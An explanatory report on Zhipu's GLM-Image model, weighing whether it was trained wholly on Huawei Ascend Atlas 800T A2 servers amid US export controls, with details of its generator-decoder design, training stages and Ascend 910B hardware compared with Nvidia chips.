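# Training GLM-Image on Huawei Ascend Atlas 800T A2 servers and MindSpore

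## GLM-Image, Zhipu and the limits on buying US chips

GLM-Image, which the Beijing company Zhipu released on 14 January 2026, generates images from written prompts and edits pictures that users supply. The announcement drew attention mainly because of the hardware. According to Invezz's *China's Zhipu trains AI image model on Huawei Ascend chips amid sanctions* (2026), Zhipu said it had trained the model with Huawei's Ascend Atlas 800T A2 server and Huawei's MindSpore software. Zhipu described GLM-Image as the first state-of-the-art multimodal model in China to complete its training on domestic hardware. (A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, here text and images.) Most developers of large models train them on chips from Nvidia, a US company, and US export rules have kept Nvidia's best chips out of China for years.

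Huawei's side published its own account the same day. MindSpore's *智谱联合昇腾+昇思，开源首个自主创新算力底座训练的多模态SOTA模型* (2026) says that Ascend processors and the MindSpore framework supported the whole process from data to training, but it is less clear about whether that covers every part of the model.

Zhipu released the model with open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that the network learned in training and run the model on their own machine. Users can also pay Zhipu to run it for them through an API, a connection between their software and the company's servers. TMTPost's *Zhupu, Huawei Open China's First SOTA Multimodal Model Trained on Domestic Chip* (2026) gives the price as 0.1 yuan per image, about 1.5 US cents, with a faster version to follow. Outsiders can use the open weights to test what the model can do, but not to find out which chips it was trained on, because the file holds the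 same kind of numbers whichever chips were used.

### The two parts of the model

GLM-Image makes a picture in two stages. According to Zhipu AI's model card, *GLM-Image*, the first stage is an autoregressive generator with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the second is a diffusion decoder with 7 billion. The generator predicts one token after another, much as a chatbot does, but its tokens represent pieces of an image instead of pieces of words. It first produces a compact version of about 256 tokens, then expands this to between 1,000 and 4,000, depending on the resolution. Zhipu built the generator from the weights of its earlier language model GLM-4-9B-0414 and enlarged the vocabulary to include image tokens. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-Image uses "semantic tokens"* explains that the tokens determine the picture's content and layout, and that the diffusion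 decoder then turns them into an image of 1,024 to 2,048 pixels. The diffusion decoder works on a compressed representation of the picture, starting from random noise and removing it step by step. An extra module, the Glyph Encoder, helps it draw legible lettering.

### Zhipu's position in January 2026

Zhipu's legal name, which it uses in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, is Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited. It has called itself Z.ai outside China since a 2025 rebranding, which eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* (2026) mentions, but much English-language coverage still calls it Zhipu or Zhipu AI. The company dates from 2019 and grew out of Tsinghua University.

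Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, six days before GLM-Image came out. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised the company, says the listing raised about HK$4.35 billion and was the world's first by a large-model developer. The debut valued Zhipu at roughly HK$55.5 billion (US$7.1 billion), according to figures in Caixin's *China’s Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). By the time the company announced GLM-Image, the shares had risen more than 80%. Invezz connects that rise with investors' enthusiasm for Chinese AI chips, so Zhipu's new shareholders were inclined to welcome the news about Ascend.

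Zhipu's 2025 accounts show revenue of RMB 724 million, research and development spending of RMB 3.18 billion, and a loss of RMB 4.72 billion. About 74% of the revenue came from installing models on customers' own computers or private clouds. Some of those customers presumably run Chinese chips or expect to, and a model that Zhipu has already worked on with Huawei is easier for them to buy. That would give Zhipu a commercial reason to train on Ascend even if it could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

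On 16 January 2025, the US government added Zhipu and nine related firms to the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that the Commerce Department considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. It did so on the grounds that they advance China's military modernization through AI research (Federal Register, 2025). Anyone who wants to supply Zhipu with any item under US export regulations now needs a license, and officials review applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning that they refuse by default. The license requirement covers even Nvidia chips slow enough to fall outside the ordinary chip controls, which depend on a chip's speed.

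Zhipu immediately objected, saying that the decision had no factual basis and that the listing would not significantly affect its business because it already had all the core technology it needed, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*. A company preparing to sell shares would be expected to say this, and it is hard to check. In its 2025 results, Knowledge Atlas Technology reported a shortage of computing power from February 2026 on, but attributed it to a surge in demand rather than export controls.

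### Which Nvidia chips a Chinese company could get

In mid-January 2026, whether Chinese firms that were not on the Entity List could buy US chips depended on both the US and Chinese governments. Washington was loosening its rules, while Beijing told companies not to buy.

The H20 was the weaker of the two chips at issue. President Trump banned its sale to China in 2025 and then allowed it again. But from around August 2025 Beijing blocked the sales in practice, as the Reuters story *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, published in The Standard, recounts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had shrunk to zero.

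Reuters describes the H200 as Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip, with roughly six times the performance of the H20. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, issued the rule allowing this on 13 January 2026, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The GLM-Image announcement came after the rule was issued and before it took effect on 15 January.

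The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits. The first is a "total processing performance" of 21,000, which is a chip's peak number of operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. By Nvidia's specifications, the H200 is well below both limits, with a total processing performance of about 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both, so the presumption of denial still applies to it.

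Getting under the ceilings only earns an application a hearing. The exporter must certify, among other things, that:

- US customers will not have to wait longer because of the sale
- the processing power shipped to China will stay at or below half of what US customers have received in the same product
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before they leave
- no party to the transaction is on the Entity List, and no listed party will get remote access to the chips

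The last condition barred Zhipu from importing H200s under the new policy. It also barred other Chinese companies from importing H200s to rent to Zhipu over the internet.

*China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026) relayed a report on 8 January that Chinese officials had asked some technology companies to halt their H200 orders. The following week, customs authorities told their agents that the chip could not enter the country, and officials summoned technology companies to meetings on 13 January and told them not to buy it unless necessary. One of Reuters' anonymous sources said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". The sources did not know whether the measure was formal or temporary. They also did not know the motive, which could have been to protect Chinese chipmakers or to gain leverage in trade talks. Chinese companies had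 reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock.

Beijing eased the block later in January by approving a first batch of purchases, though according to a report carried by LexisNexis, nobody knew how many more companies would get approval or by what criteria. But on the day Zhipu announced GLM-Image, Chinese companies had practically no dependable way to import new Nvidia chips suited to large training runs, and Zhipu's access was even less dependable than its competitors'.

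None of these rules took away chips that were already in China. Zhipu could lawfully keep using any Nvidia hardware it had bought before January 2025, and the remote-access condition covers only chips exported under the new policy. The restrictions give Zhipu a strong reason to train on Ascend, but they don't establish whether it did so or for how much of the model.

### What training involves

A neural network is a long calculation with billions of adjustable parameters. To train one, a developer feeds it a batch of examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and works backward through the calculation to find the gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. The training program then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process with the next batch, often hundreds of thousands of times.

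Training usually starts with pretraining, the largest phase, in which the network learns from a huge collection of general data. Post-training then shapes the model's behavior. It includes supervised fine-tuning, where the network learns from selected examples of good output, and reinforcement learning, where a procedure scores the network's outputs and the training program makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Zhipu used both phases for GLM-Image. During reinforcement learning, it gave the autoregressive generator, one half of the model, feedback on aesthetics and agreement with the prompt. It gave the other half, the diffusion decoder, feedback on fine detail and accurate lettering.

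Inference, or running the finished model, needs less hardware than training because the parameters stay fixed and there is no backward pass. vLLM's *GLM Image*, a guide to serving the model, specifies a single H100-class Nvidia GPU and lists the weights at about 33 gigabytes, roughly the size of 16 billion parameters at two bytes each. The model also fits on one card of a Huawei Atlas 800I A2 server, according to the instructions in GitCode's *GLM-Image*.

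Training the same network takes much more memory than running it, because the chips must hold the gradients and the running averages that guide each update as well as the parameters. With Adam, the most common update method, this usually takes 16 bytes per parameter. The 9-billion-parameter generator alone would then need 9 × 16 = 144 gigabytes, plus space for intermediate results, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. Time is the larger problem. A single chip would need years to process a large model's training data, so developers spread the work over many accelerators, which are chips like Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend NPUs that specialize in neural-network arithmetic. Typically each accelerator, or group of accelerators, processes its own share of the batch. They then combine their gradients over a network so that every copy of the model makes the same update. Because this happens at every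 step, faster chips have to wait for slower ones.

### The software between the model and the chip

Researchers describe the network in Python using a framework, rather than writing instructions for the chip directly. The framework computes the gradients, divides the job among the accelerators and breaks it into operators, which are single units of computation such as multiplying two matrices or adding two lists of numbers. Most of the field uses PyTorch, and MindSpore is Huawei's counterpart.

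The framework runs on top of a software layer specific to the chip. This layer contains a tuned program for each operator and manages the chip's memory and the traffic between chips. Nvidia's layer is CUDA with its libraries, and Huawei's is CANN. A model that uses only common operators can move from one to the other with fairly small changes. But if a research team has written its own operators in CUDA to gain speed, someone has to rewrite them for the new chip.

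Each server also splits the work between a host and a device. The host is the CPU side, which runs the Python program and issues operators one after another. The device is the accelerator, here an NPU, which executes them. According to MindSpore, a single host thread on an Ascend server often can't issue operators as fast as the NPU computes them, which leaves the NPU idle.

Training is harder than inference to move to a new chip. An idle NPU during inference makes one image arrive slightly late, but in training the delay recurs at every step on every accelerator, and the developer pays for all of them while they wait. Training also needs a backward version of every operator to produce gradients, which inference doesn't require. Chips differ slightly in how they round numbers, and while a rounding error at inference affects one image, in training it enters the parameters and carries into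 all later steps, where it can build up until the model stops improving. A run that lasts for weeks also has to keep going despite hardware failures, since a failure in one server can stop all the others. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating images and updating the model, so it needs both inference and training to work well on the same machines.

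## Company statements on which parts were trained on Ascend

Zhipu and Huawei both presented GLM-Image as trained entirely on Ascend. But when they gave details and named the Atlas 800T A2, they mentioned only the autoregressive generator. It is unclear whether they meant to include the diffusion decoder, which has 7 billion of the model's 16 billion parameters.

### The Chinese wording

Zhipu states in its Chinese announcement that the whole process from data to training ran on Ascend, but in the detailed bullet point it names only the model's autoregressive base. MindSpore's post of the same day follows this pattern in much the same words, so one company probably adapted the other's text. If so, the two announcements count as one piece of evidence.

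MindSpore claims several times in its post that training was done on Ascend, but it varies in what it says was trained. In the opening paragraph, it says that Ascend NPUs and the MindSpore framework provided "full-process support from data to training" and helped Zhipu produce the first state-of-the-art model trained throughout on a domestic computing base. This claim refers to the model without qualification. A later bullet point repeats the claim in its heading, then says that the model's "autoregressive structure" went through the full process, from data preprocessing to large-scale training, on Atlas 800T A2 machines with MindSpore. No other sentence in the post names that server. In the part on performance, MindSpore refers more broadly to "GLM-Image series models" and says its features sped up data processing, pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

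"Full process" and "throughout" mean that training ran on Ascend from its first phase to its last. Only the bullet point addresses which of the two networks was trained this way. An English phrase like "trained entirely on Ascend" doesn't distinguish between all phases of training and both networks.

In the bullet point, "the model's autoregressive structure" might be a loose name for all of GLM-Image, since MindSpore elsewhere in the post calls the whole model a "discrete autoregressive image generation model". The wording may not have been chosen carefully, as two bullets earlier the post has "diffusion encoder" where it should have "diffusion decoder". Zhipu's version is harder to read as covering the whole model, because its word for "base" usually means a foundation model in Chinese writing about AI, and the diffusion decoder isn't one.

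### The English documents and the press

Zhipu AI doesn't mention any hardware in its English technical blog, or any training hardware in its Chinese model card. In the English project description on GitHub, the only chip it mentions is Nvidia's H100, on which it timed the finished model. These technical documents are where an engineer would look for the training setup, and they don't support the announcement about training on Ascend. They don't contradict it either, since a developer can train on one chip and test on another, and most people outside China who download the model will run it on Nvidia hardware.

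English news reports dropped the qualification. tech360.tv's *Zhipu AI Advances China's Chip Independence With Huawei-Trained Model*, a summary of a *South China Morning Post* story, reports Zhipu as saying that GLM-Image's "entire training process, from data preparation to the final run" used the Atlas 800T A2. TMTPost reported the same sequence, from data preparation to model training. Both sentences look like the Chinese bullet point with "GLM-Image" in place of "the model's autoregressive structure". Zhipu may have told a reporter directly that the claim covers the whole model, but the close match makes a shortened translation more likely. The Decoder wrote that Zhipu "likely used" the Atlas 800T A2, but still reported the claim as one about training entirely on Chinese hardware. The broad version's appearance in several outlets therefore adds little evidence for it.

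### How the generator and decoder fit together

If the two networks had to learn together, training one on Ascend would mean training both there. They don't have to. *Four-Step Text-Bearing Image Generation via Distillation with Local Response Regularization* (2026), a paper about making GLM-Image faster, sets out the connections in a few equations. The generator A turns the prompt c into a list of image tokens, p = A(c). The glyph encoder E takes only the words that should appear in the picture and turns them into a second input, g = E(glyph(c)). The decoder F then computes

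v = F(xₜ, g, p, t)

where xₜ is the picture at its current stage of denoising, t is the point the process has reached, and v is the direction in which to change the picture next. The prompt itself isn't among the decoder's inputs. Everything the decoder knows about the user's request reaches it through the tokens and the lettering. This is presumably why Zhipu AI tells users to put any text they want in the image inside quotation marks, since the program has to find those words in the prompt.

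Zhipu took GLM-Image's tokenizer, the component that converts pictures into tokens, from an image generator that Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed at the Chinese company Tencent and described in *X-Omni*. The tokenizer divides a picture into small squares. An image encoder describes each square as a long list of numbers, and a vector quantizer replaces that list with one entry from a fixed codebook of 16,384 entries. Geng and colleagues trained the tokenizer on tasks that require understanding pictures, not on reproducing their pixels, so a token records what a square shows (part of an ear or a stroke of a letter) better than its exact colors and textures.

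GLM-Image uses about 1,024 tokens for a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Each token selects one of 16,384 entries and so carries 14 bits of information (2¹⁴ = 16,384), for a total of less than 2 kilobytes. The uncompressed pixels take about 3 megabytes. This comparison exaggerates the gap because pictures are very redundant, but the decoder still has to generate a great deal of detail that the tokens don't specify, such as skin, fabric and the exact edge of every letter. The decoder is itself a large generative model, so a training claim that excludes it doesn't cover much of what produces the finished image.

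The decoder can learn to rebuild images from tokens without the generator. Geng and colleagues trained theirs on real images that they had run through the tokenizer. The four-step paper shows that GLM-Image's own decoder can also learn separately. It kept the generator and the glyph encoder fixed and trained a new version of the decoder to do its job in fewer steps. Zhipu could have given the two networks to two teams with different chips and frameworks, as long as both teams used the same tokenizer. The design is therefore compatible with the narrow reading of the announcement, but it is not evidence that Zhipu split the training this way.

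### Training the generator

To turn the language model GLM-4-9B-0414 into an image generator, Zhipu changed both ends of the network, according to its technical blog. At the input, an embedding table converts each word or piece of a word into numbers. Zhipu froze this table so that training would not change it, and added a second table for image tokens. It also installed a new output head, the final layer, which scores every possible next token, so that the network would predict image tokens. Zhipu continued training the layers in between, starting from the weights they had learned from text.

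The task was the same as in a language model. Given the prompt and the image tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next in the example. Zhipu did this in three stages with increasingly large pictures:

| Stage | Picture width | Tokens per picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 pixels | 256 |
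| 2 | 512 pixels | 1,024 |
| 3 | 512 to 1,024 pixels | 1,024 to 4,096 |

Each token covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, so a square picture 256 pixels wide has 16 × 16 = 256 tokens and one 1,024 pixels wide has 64 × 64 = 4,096. The largest pictures need 16 times as many tokens as the smallest and at least 16 times as much computation. Training on small pictures first lets the network learn what objects look like and how prompts relate to pictures while each example still takes little computation.

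The finished model makes images of 1,024 to 2,048 pixels on a side from the same 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. Each token then represents a square of 32 by 32 pixels, which is consistent with Zhipu's requirement that image dimensions be divisible by 32. So the generator was trained on images half as wide and half as high as the final ones, and the decoder doubles both dimensions.

During the 256-pixel stage, the generator produced its tokens in raster order, row by row from the top left. This becomes awkward with thousands of tokens, because the network has to generate the upper part of the picture in detail before anything lower down. For larger pictures, Zhipu therefore added the compact version of about 256 tokens, which fixes the layout before the generator produces the full set.

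All of this falls within the narrow claim, which covers the generator "from data preprocessing to large-scale training". Neither company explains what the preprocessing involved, but it can take a lot of computing in a project like this. For X-Omni, Geng and colleagues collected about 200 million images and used a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model to write a detailed caption for each one. They also ran the images through the tokenizer, which yielded 600 billion tokens of text and image data. If Zhipu prepared its data similarly on Ascend, the NPUs ran several large networks before the generator's training began.

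### Training the decoder

Zhipu based the decoder's design on CogView4, its earlier image generator. The decoder is a single-stream diffusion transformer. It has the same general kind of layers as a language model, and they process the picture and the accompanying information together as one sequence.

It learns by flow matching. In the usual version of this method, the training program takes a compressed picture x₀ and an equal amount of random noise ε, picks a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

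xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

The network receives the mixture and is trained to predict v = ε − x₀, the direction from the picture to the noise. The error is the squared difference between the predicted and true directions. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step opposite the predicted direction. Zhipu's sample code takes 50 steps.

Training the decoder puts different demands on a chip and its software than next-token prediction does. The decoder processes the entire picture at every step and predicts continuous numbers, whereas the generator chooses each token from a list. Both networks are transformers, and most of their arithmetic is matrix multiplication. But a team that has the generator training well on Ascend still has work to do on the decoder, including new data handling and separate checks that the loss falls as it should. What Huawei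 achieved therefore depends on whether the narrow or the broad reading of the announcement is correct.

Zhipu describes the decoder as following CogView4's design, and this leaves open whether it also reused some of CogView4's weights.

### Reinforcement learning for each part

After pretraining, Zhipu improved the generator and the decoder separately with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The program has the model produce a group of different outputs for one prompt and gives each a reward r. It then compares every output with the rest of its group:

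Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The update makes output i more likely if Aᵢ is positive, meaning the output scored above its group's average, and less likely if Aᵢ is negative. A limit on the size of each change and a penalty for moving far from a reference version of the model keep training stable. GRPO doesn't need a second network to estimate how good an output should be, which saves computation. When training X-Omni with GRPO, Geng and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt and ran 200 updates.

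Zhipu calls the generator's feedback low-frequency, meaning it concerns a picture's broad features, and the decoder's high-frequency. Geng and colleagues had applied GRPO only to their generator, and they considered reinforcement learning less mature for diffusion models than for autoregressive ones. Reinforcement learning on the decoder was therefore probably the least standard phase of GLM-Image's training, and it would be the most interesting one to see on new hardware. Neither company specifically names the hardware used for it.

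The generator depends on the decoder more during reinforcement learning than during pretraining, because its tokens have to be turned into a picture before the result can be scored. Geng and colleagues used their finished decoder for this, without training it further, and passed the pictures to several reward models. One was a vision-language model that judged whether the image matched the prompt. It had 32 billion parameters, twice as many as all of GLM-Image. Others estimated human preferences, and two text-recognition systems checked the spelling.

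If Zhipu worked the same way, the decoder and reward models had to run during the generator's reinforcement learning. MindSpore includes reinforcement learning among the phases it sped up, so at least the decoder probably ran on Ascend during training. But running a network is much easier than training it, so this would not show that the decoder was trained on Ascend. Zhipu could also have sent the tokens to other machines for decoding and scoring.

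### Weights from earlier models

Zhipu started training GLM-Image's generator from the weights of GLM-4-9B-0414, part of a model series it introduced in April 2025. In the model card, *GLM-4-9B-0414*, Zhipu states that it trained the largest model in the series, which has 32 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. Its introduction to the series covers data and training methods but not the chips used.

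The chips were more likely Nvidia's, though the evidence is indirect and not proof. According to tech360.tv's summary, a person familiar with the matter said in January 2026 that Ascend's value for training Zhipu's flagship language models was still undetermined. The same article describes Nvidia as dominant in the development of China's most advanced models. It adds that the few models developers had publicly linked to domestic chips came from second-tier companies such as iFlytek. If Zhipu had already pretrained its 2025 language models on Ascend, Ascend's value would have been less uncertain, and the company would have had a strong commercial reason to advertise it. The Entity List also did not stop Zhipu from using Nvidia chips it already owned.

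Most of the computing behind the generator's current weights may well have taken place before the Ascend run started, when the language model was pretrained. Zhipu hasn't published how much data it used to train the generator on images, but X-Omni is a fair comparison because it has the same basic design and a 7-billion-parameter language model. Geng and colleagues pretrained it on 713 billion tokens, in stages of 42 billion, 629 billion and 42 billion. If Zhipu used about as much for GLM-Image, and its 9-billion-parameter language model saw as much text as the larger model in its family, the language pretraining used about 21 times as many tokens as the image training, in a network of nearly the same size. Both figures come from related models, and either could be far off.

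The generator still uses much of that earlier learning. It can follow a long prompt about a recipe or the water cycle because the language model had already learned to read such text. The frozen embedding table should be an exact copy of the language model's, and anyone can check this by comparing them, since both models are public. A match would confirm where the weights came from, but not which chips were used to train them.

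There is direct evidence that US hardware was used in training the tokenizer. Zhipu AI says on the model card that the GLM-Image release includes tokenizer and image encoder weights from X-Omni. Geng and colleagues built the X-Omni tokenizer on SigLIP2-g, a Google image encoder with about 1 billion parameters. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report that they trained this family of encoders on up to 2,048 of Google's TPU v5e chips, using 10 billion images with captions in 109 languages. Geng and colleagues don't name the hardware they used to add the quantizer and align it with a small language model.

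This encoder is small compared with the generator and the decoder, but the generator's training depended on it. It assigned a token to each patch of every training picture, and the generator learned to predict those tokens. Users who start from a text prompt don't need the encoder, because the generator produces the tokens itself, but editing an uploaded picture requires the encoder to convert that picture into tokens.

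AI developers routinely start from existing weights, and when they say they trained a model on certain chips, they normally mean the training they did themselves. In that sense, Zhipu's claim about the generator can be true even though the language model and the image encoder came from elsewhere. But according to The Decoder, Zhipu also makes the much bigger claim that GLM-Image proves developers don't need Western chips to build a strong multimodal model. GLM-Image can't prove this, because its tokens depend on an encoder trained on Google's TPUs. Proof would require a model whose components, including the starting weights, all came from documented training runs on Chinese chips.

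| Component | Where it came from | Training hardware stated |
|---|---|---|
| Starting language model | Zhipu's GLM-4-9B-0414 | None |
| X-Omni tokenizer | Tencent, which built it on Google's SigLIP 2 | Google TPU v5e for SigLIP 2; none for Tencent's additions |
| Autoregressive generator | GLM-4-9B-0414, with new layers for image tokens and further training by Zhipu | Atlas 800T A2, with MindSpore |
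| Diffusion decoder | Zhipu, following the design of CogView4 | None specifically; Ascend if the general statements cover the whole model |
| Glyph encoder | No origin on the model card | None |
| Reward models | No names on the model card | None |

### Whether "entirely" includes the decoder

The companies' general statements favor the broad reading. Zhipu and Huawei both say that GLM-Image was trained throughout on domestic hardware, which an ordinary reader would take to include both halves of the model. If Zhipu had trained 7 billion of the 16 billion parameters on Nvidia chips, that claim would be badly misleading, and several people at both companies would know it. Zhipu had also been a listed company for only six days, a bad time to publish a claim that a former employee could contradict.

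MindSpore's claim also covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the generator went through both phases, so the claim could be true even if the decoder was never trained on Ascend. A better clue that the decoder was trained there is that MindSpore's list of optimizations includes an operator that stabilizes the late part of diffusion training, which the generator has no use for. However, MindSpore describes the operator as part of Huawei's CANN library and doesn't say that Zhipu used it for GLM-Image.

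The bullet point, however, names only the autoregressive generator. Both companies were writing to promote domestic computing, and claiming the whole model would have taken only a few more characters. When promotional writing includes a limit that makes the achievement smaller, there is usually a reason. Perhaps Zhipu trained the decoder partly or wholly on other hardware, and somebody made sure that the bullet point was accurate. This is plausible because the decoder resembles CogView4, so Zhipu would already have had working code for that kind of model and may have seen no need to move it. Alternatively, the writer may have named only the generator because it was the new and interesting half, as Zhipu was promoting GLM-Image as the first open autoregressive image generator of industrial quality.

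The wording supports a firm conclusion only about the generator. Both companies state that Zhipu trained it on the Atlas 800T A2 with MindSpore, from data preparation through large-scale training. The headline and the diffusion operator make some use of Ascend for the decoder plausible, perhaps more likely than not, but both companies' statements are also consistent with Zhipu having trained the decoder on Nvidia GPUs and counted only the autoregressive base as the model.

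## Hardware documents on the Atlas 800T A2 server

The most specific detail Zhipu and Huawei disclosed about the hardware behind GLM-Image is the server model, the Atlas 800T A2. Huawei sells this server as a standard product, so others have run experiments on it and described its hardware. Their findings apply to Zhipu's machines if Zhipu used the standard configuration, which is likely, though neither company has confirmed it.

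Huawei publishes little detail about the server. Its English product page, *Atlas 800T A2 Training Server*, mostly lists industries that might use the server. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* that Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for its processor. Most of the available figures come from researchers who work with Ascend machines.

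### The chip inside the server

The Atlas 800T A2 contains the Ascend 910B, which came after the original 910 and before the 910C. Some press reports on GLM-Image misidentified the chip as the Ascend 910C, and others called it only "Ascend 910".

In *MixServe*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested a system for running language models on four Atlas 800T A2 servers, each with eight 910B NPUs. According to nndeploy's *Building Ascend Environment*, a third-party installation guide, Atlas 800 A2 users should install the "910b" version of Huawei's operator package. The 910C belongs to the later A3 series, which Huawei's *Ascend Product Overview* lists separately from the A2 series. According to *IndexServe* (2026), an A3 server holds sixteen 910C NPUs.

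The confusion is understandable, because Huawei has used the name "Ascend 910" for several generations. It launched the original chip under that name in 2019. Huawei's *Atlas 800I A2 Inference Server User Guide 08* (2025), the manual for the 800T A2's sister machine, also gives the processor as "Ascend 910". So does *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), but there the name refers to a package of two dies, which is the 910C. (A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer.)

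Authors also count the 910C differently. *IndexServe* treats each die as an NPU with 64 gigabytes of memory, so it counts 768 NPUs in Huawei's largest A3 system. Lockwood, in *Ascend 910*, counts packages, for up to 384 chips in the same system. *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms, also counts packages and lists 128 gigabytes of memory for each.

*Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists a peak of 294.9 trillion operations per second for the 910B and 378.9 trillion for each die of the 910C, or about 758 trillion for the two-die package. Anyone who mistook Zhipu's 910Bs for 910Cs would overestimate their combined peak speed by a factor of 2.6.

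### Comparison with Nvidia's A100 and H100

The table compares the 910B with Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, and H100, introduced in 2022. The Nvidia speeds come from *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on matrix multiplication on Ascend, and some of the A100 figures come from Nvidia's datasheet for its own eight-GPU server. The H100's memory size comes from *SMC-AI*, which used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A teraflop (TFLOP) is a trillion arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part, and FP16 is a 16-bit format for such numbers.

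| | Ascend 910B in the Atlas 800T A2 | Nvidia A100 | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators per server | 8 (Zhou and colleagues) | 8 (NVIDIA) | 8 (Li and colleagues) |
| Peak FP16 rate, TFLOPs per second | 294.9 (Xue and colleagues); about 400 (Li and colleagues) | 312 (*SGEMM-cube*) | 989 (*SGEMM-cube*) |
| Memory | 64 GB (Xue and colleagues) | 80 GB (NVIDIA) | 80 GB (*SMC-AI*, for the H800) |
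| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s (Xue and colleagues) | 2.04 TB/s (*SGEMM-cube*) | 3.35 TB/s (*SGEMM-cube*) |
| Links to the other accelerators in the server | 392 GB/s (Li and colleagues) | 600 GB/s (Nvidia's rating) | 900 GB/s (Nvidia's rating) |
| Network port to other servers | 200 Gb/s (Zhou and colleagues) | 200 Gb/s (NVIDIA) | 400 Gb/s (Nvidia's rating) |

Based on Xue and colleagues' figure, the 910B has about 95% of the A100's peak speed and 30% of the H100's. Developers usually train in BF16, another 16-bit format, which covers a wider range of values with less precision. The A100 and H100 have the same peak rate in both formats, and the 910B presumably does too.

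Real programs fall short of a chip's peak rate by varying amounts. Li and colleagues rated the 910B once with a calibration from running machines and once from specifications alone, and the results differed by 31%. The table is therefore good enough to place the 910B near the A100, but not to predict how long a training run would take.

### Connections within and between servers

Inside the Atlas 800T A2, a dedicated HCCS (Huawei Cache Coherent System) link joins every pair of NPUs. Huawei also uses HCCS to connect NPUs with CPUs. Zhou and colleagues give its speed as up to 480 gigabits per second, while Li and colleagues give 392 gigabytes per second. These figures roughly agree if the first describes one link and the second describes all seven links that leave an NPU, since 480 gigabits is 60 gigabytes and one seventh of 392 gigabytes is 56 gigabytes.

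This is less than half the H100's rating. For a Chinese developer, the fairer comparison is with the H800, whose links Nvidia slowed to comply with US export rules. *SMC-AI* lists the H800 at 400 gigabytes per second, about the same as the 910B.

Huawei's earlier Atlas 800 training server (model 9000) has a confusingly similar name but much weaker connections. According to TechInsights, which takes chips apart to analyze them, the original Ascend 910 had three HCCS ports, enough to connect each chip directly to three others. Huawei's *Atlas training product* accordingly shows eight NPUs in two groups of four, with no HCCS connection between the groups. The older server's network ports ran at 100 gigabits per second, according to CMC Microsystems (2021), half the A2's speed.

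Between A2 servers, the NPUs communicate over RoCE, a protocol that lets one machine read and write another's memory across an Ethernet network without involving the CPU. Each NPU's 200-gigabit port carries 25 gigabytes per second, a sixteenth of the combined bandwidth of its HCCS links. Zhou and colleagues saw the effect of this lower bandwidth when they timed communication for two large language models. Communication took little time with up to eight NPUs, all in one server, but much longer when the work was spread across several servers. They measured inference rather than training, but training uses the same connections.

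GLM-Image's generator is small enough that the slower network between servers need not have been a serious obstacle. At two bytes each, the gradients for its 9 billion parameters take up 18 gigabytes. The eight NPUs in a server can first combine their gradients over HCCS so that each holds the server's total for one eighth of the parameters, or 2.25 gigabytes. Each NPU then exchanges that share with its counterparts in the other servers. In the usual method, the NPUs pass data around a ring and each sends almost twice its share, about 4.5 gigabytes, which takes 0.18 seconds at full speed. Training steps for large models often last several seconds, and the NPUs can do part of the exchange while they are still computing.

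### How an Ascend core works

The 910B has 20 AI cores, all based on Huawei's DaVinci design. Xue and colleagues describe each AI core as one cube core and two vector cores, with a memory transfer engine that supplies them with data.

The cube unit multiplies matrices and does nothing else. In one clock cycle it can multiply two blocks of 16 by 16 numbers, which takes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 multiplications and as many additions, or 8,192 operations. A chip with 20 cores and a clock rate of 1.8 gigahertz therefore reaches

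20 × 8,192 × 1.8 billion ≈ 295 trillion operations per second,

which matches Xue and colleagues' figure. To reach the 400 trillion that Li and colleagues give, the chip would need about 27 cores at the same clock rate, or a faster clock. The likeliest explanation is that the two papers describe different grades of the chip. Huawei's CANN software distinguishes several, from 910B1 to 910B4. Zhipu hasn't named the grade it used, so the peak of one of its servers could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 3.2 quadrillion operations per second.

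Vector units do elementwise work, such as adding two lists of numbers or applying a function to every entry, and also compute sums and averages. They are more flexible than the cube unit but far slower. Xue and colleagues put the 910B's vector units at 9.2 trillion operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic, about 1/32 of the cube units' 16-bit rate.

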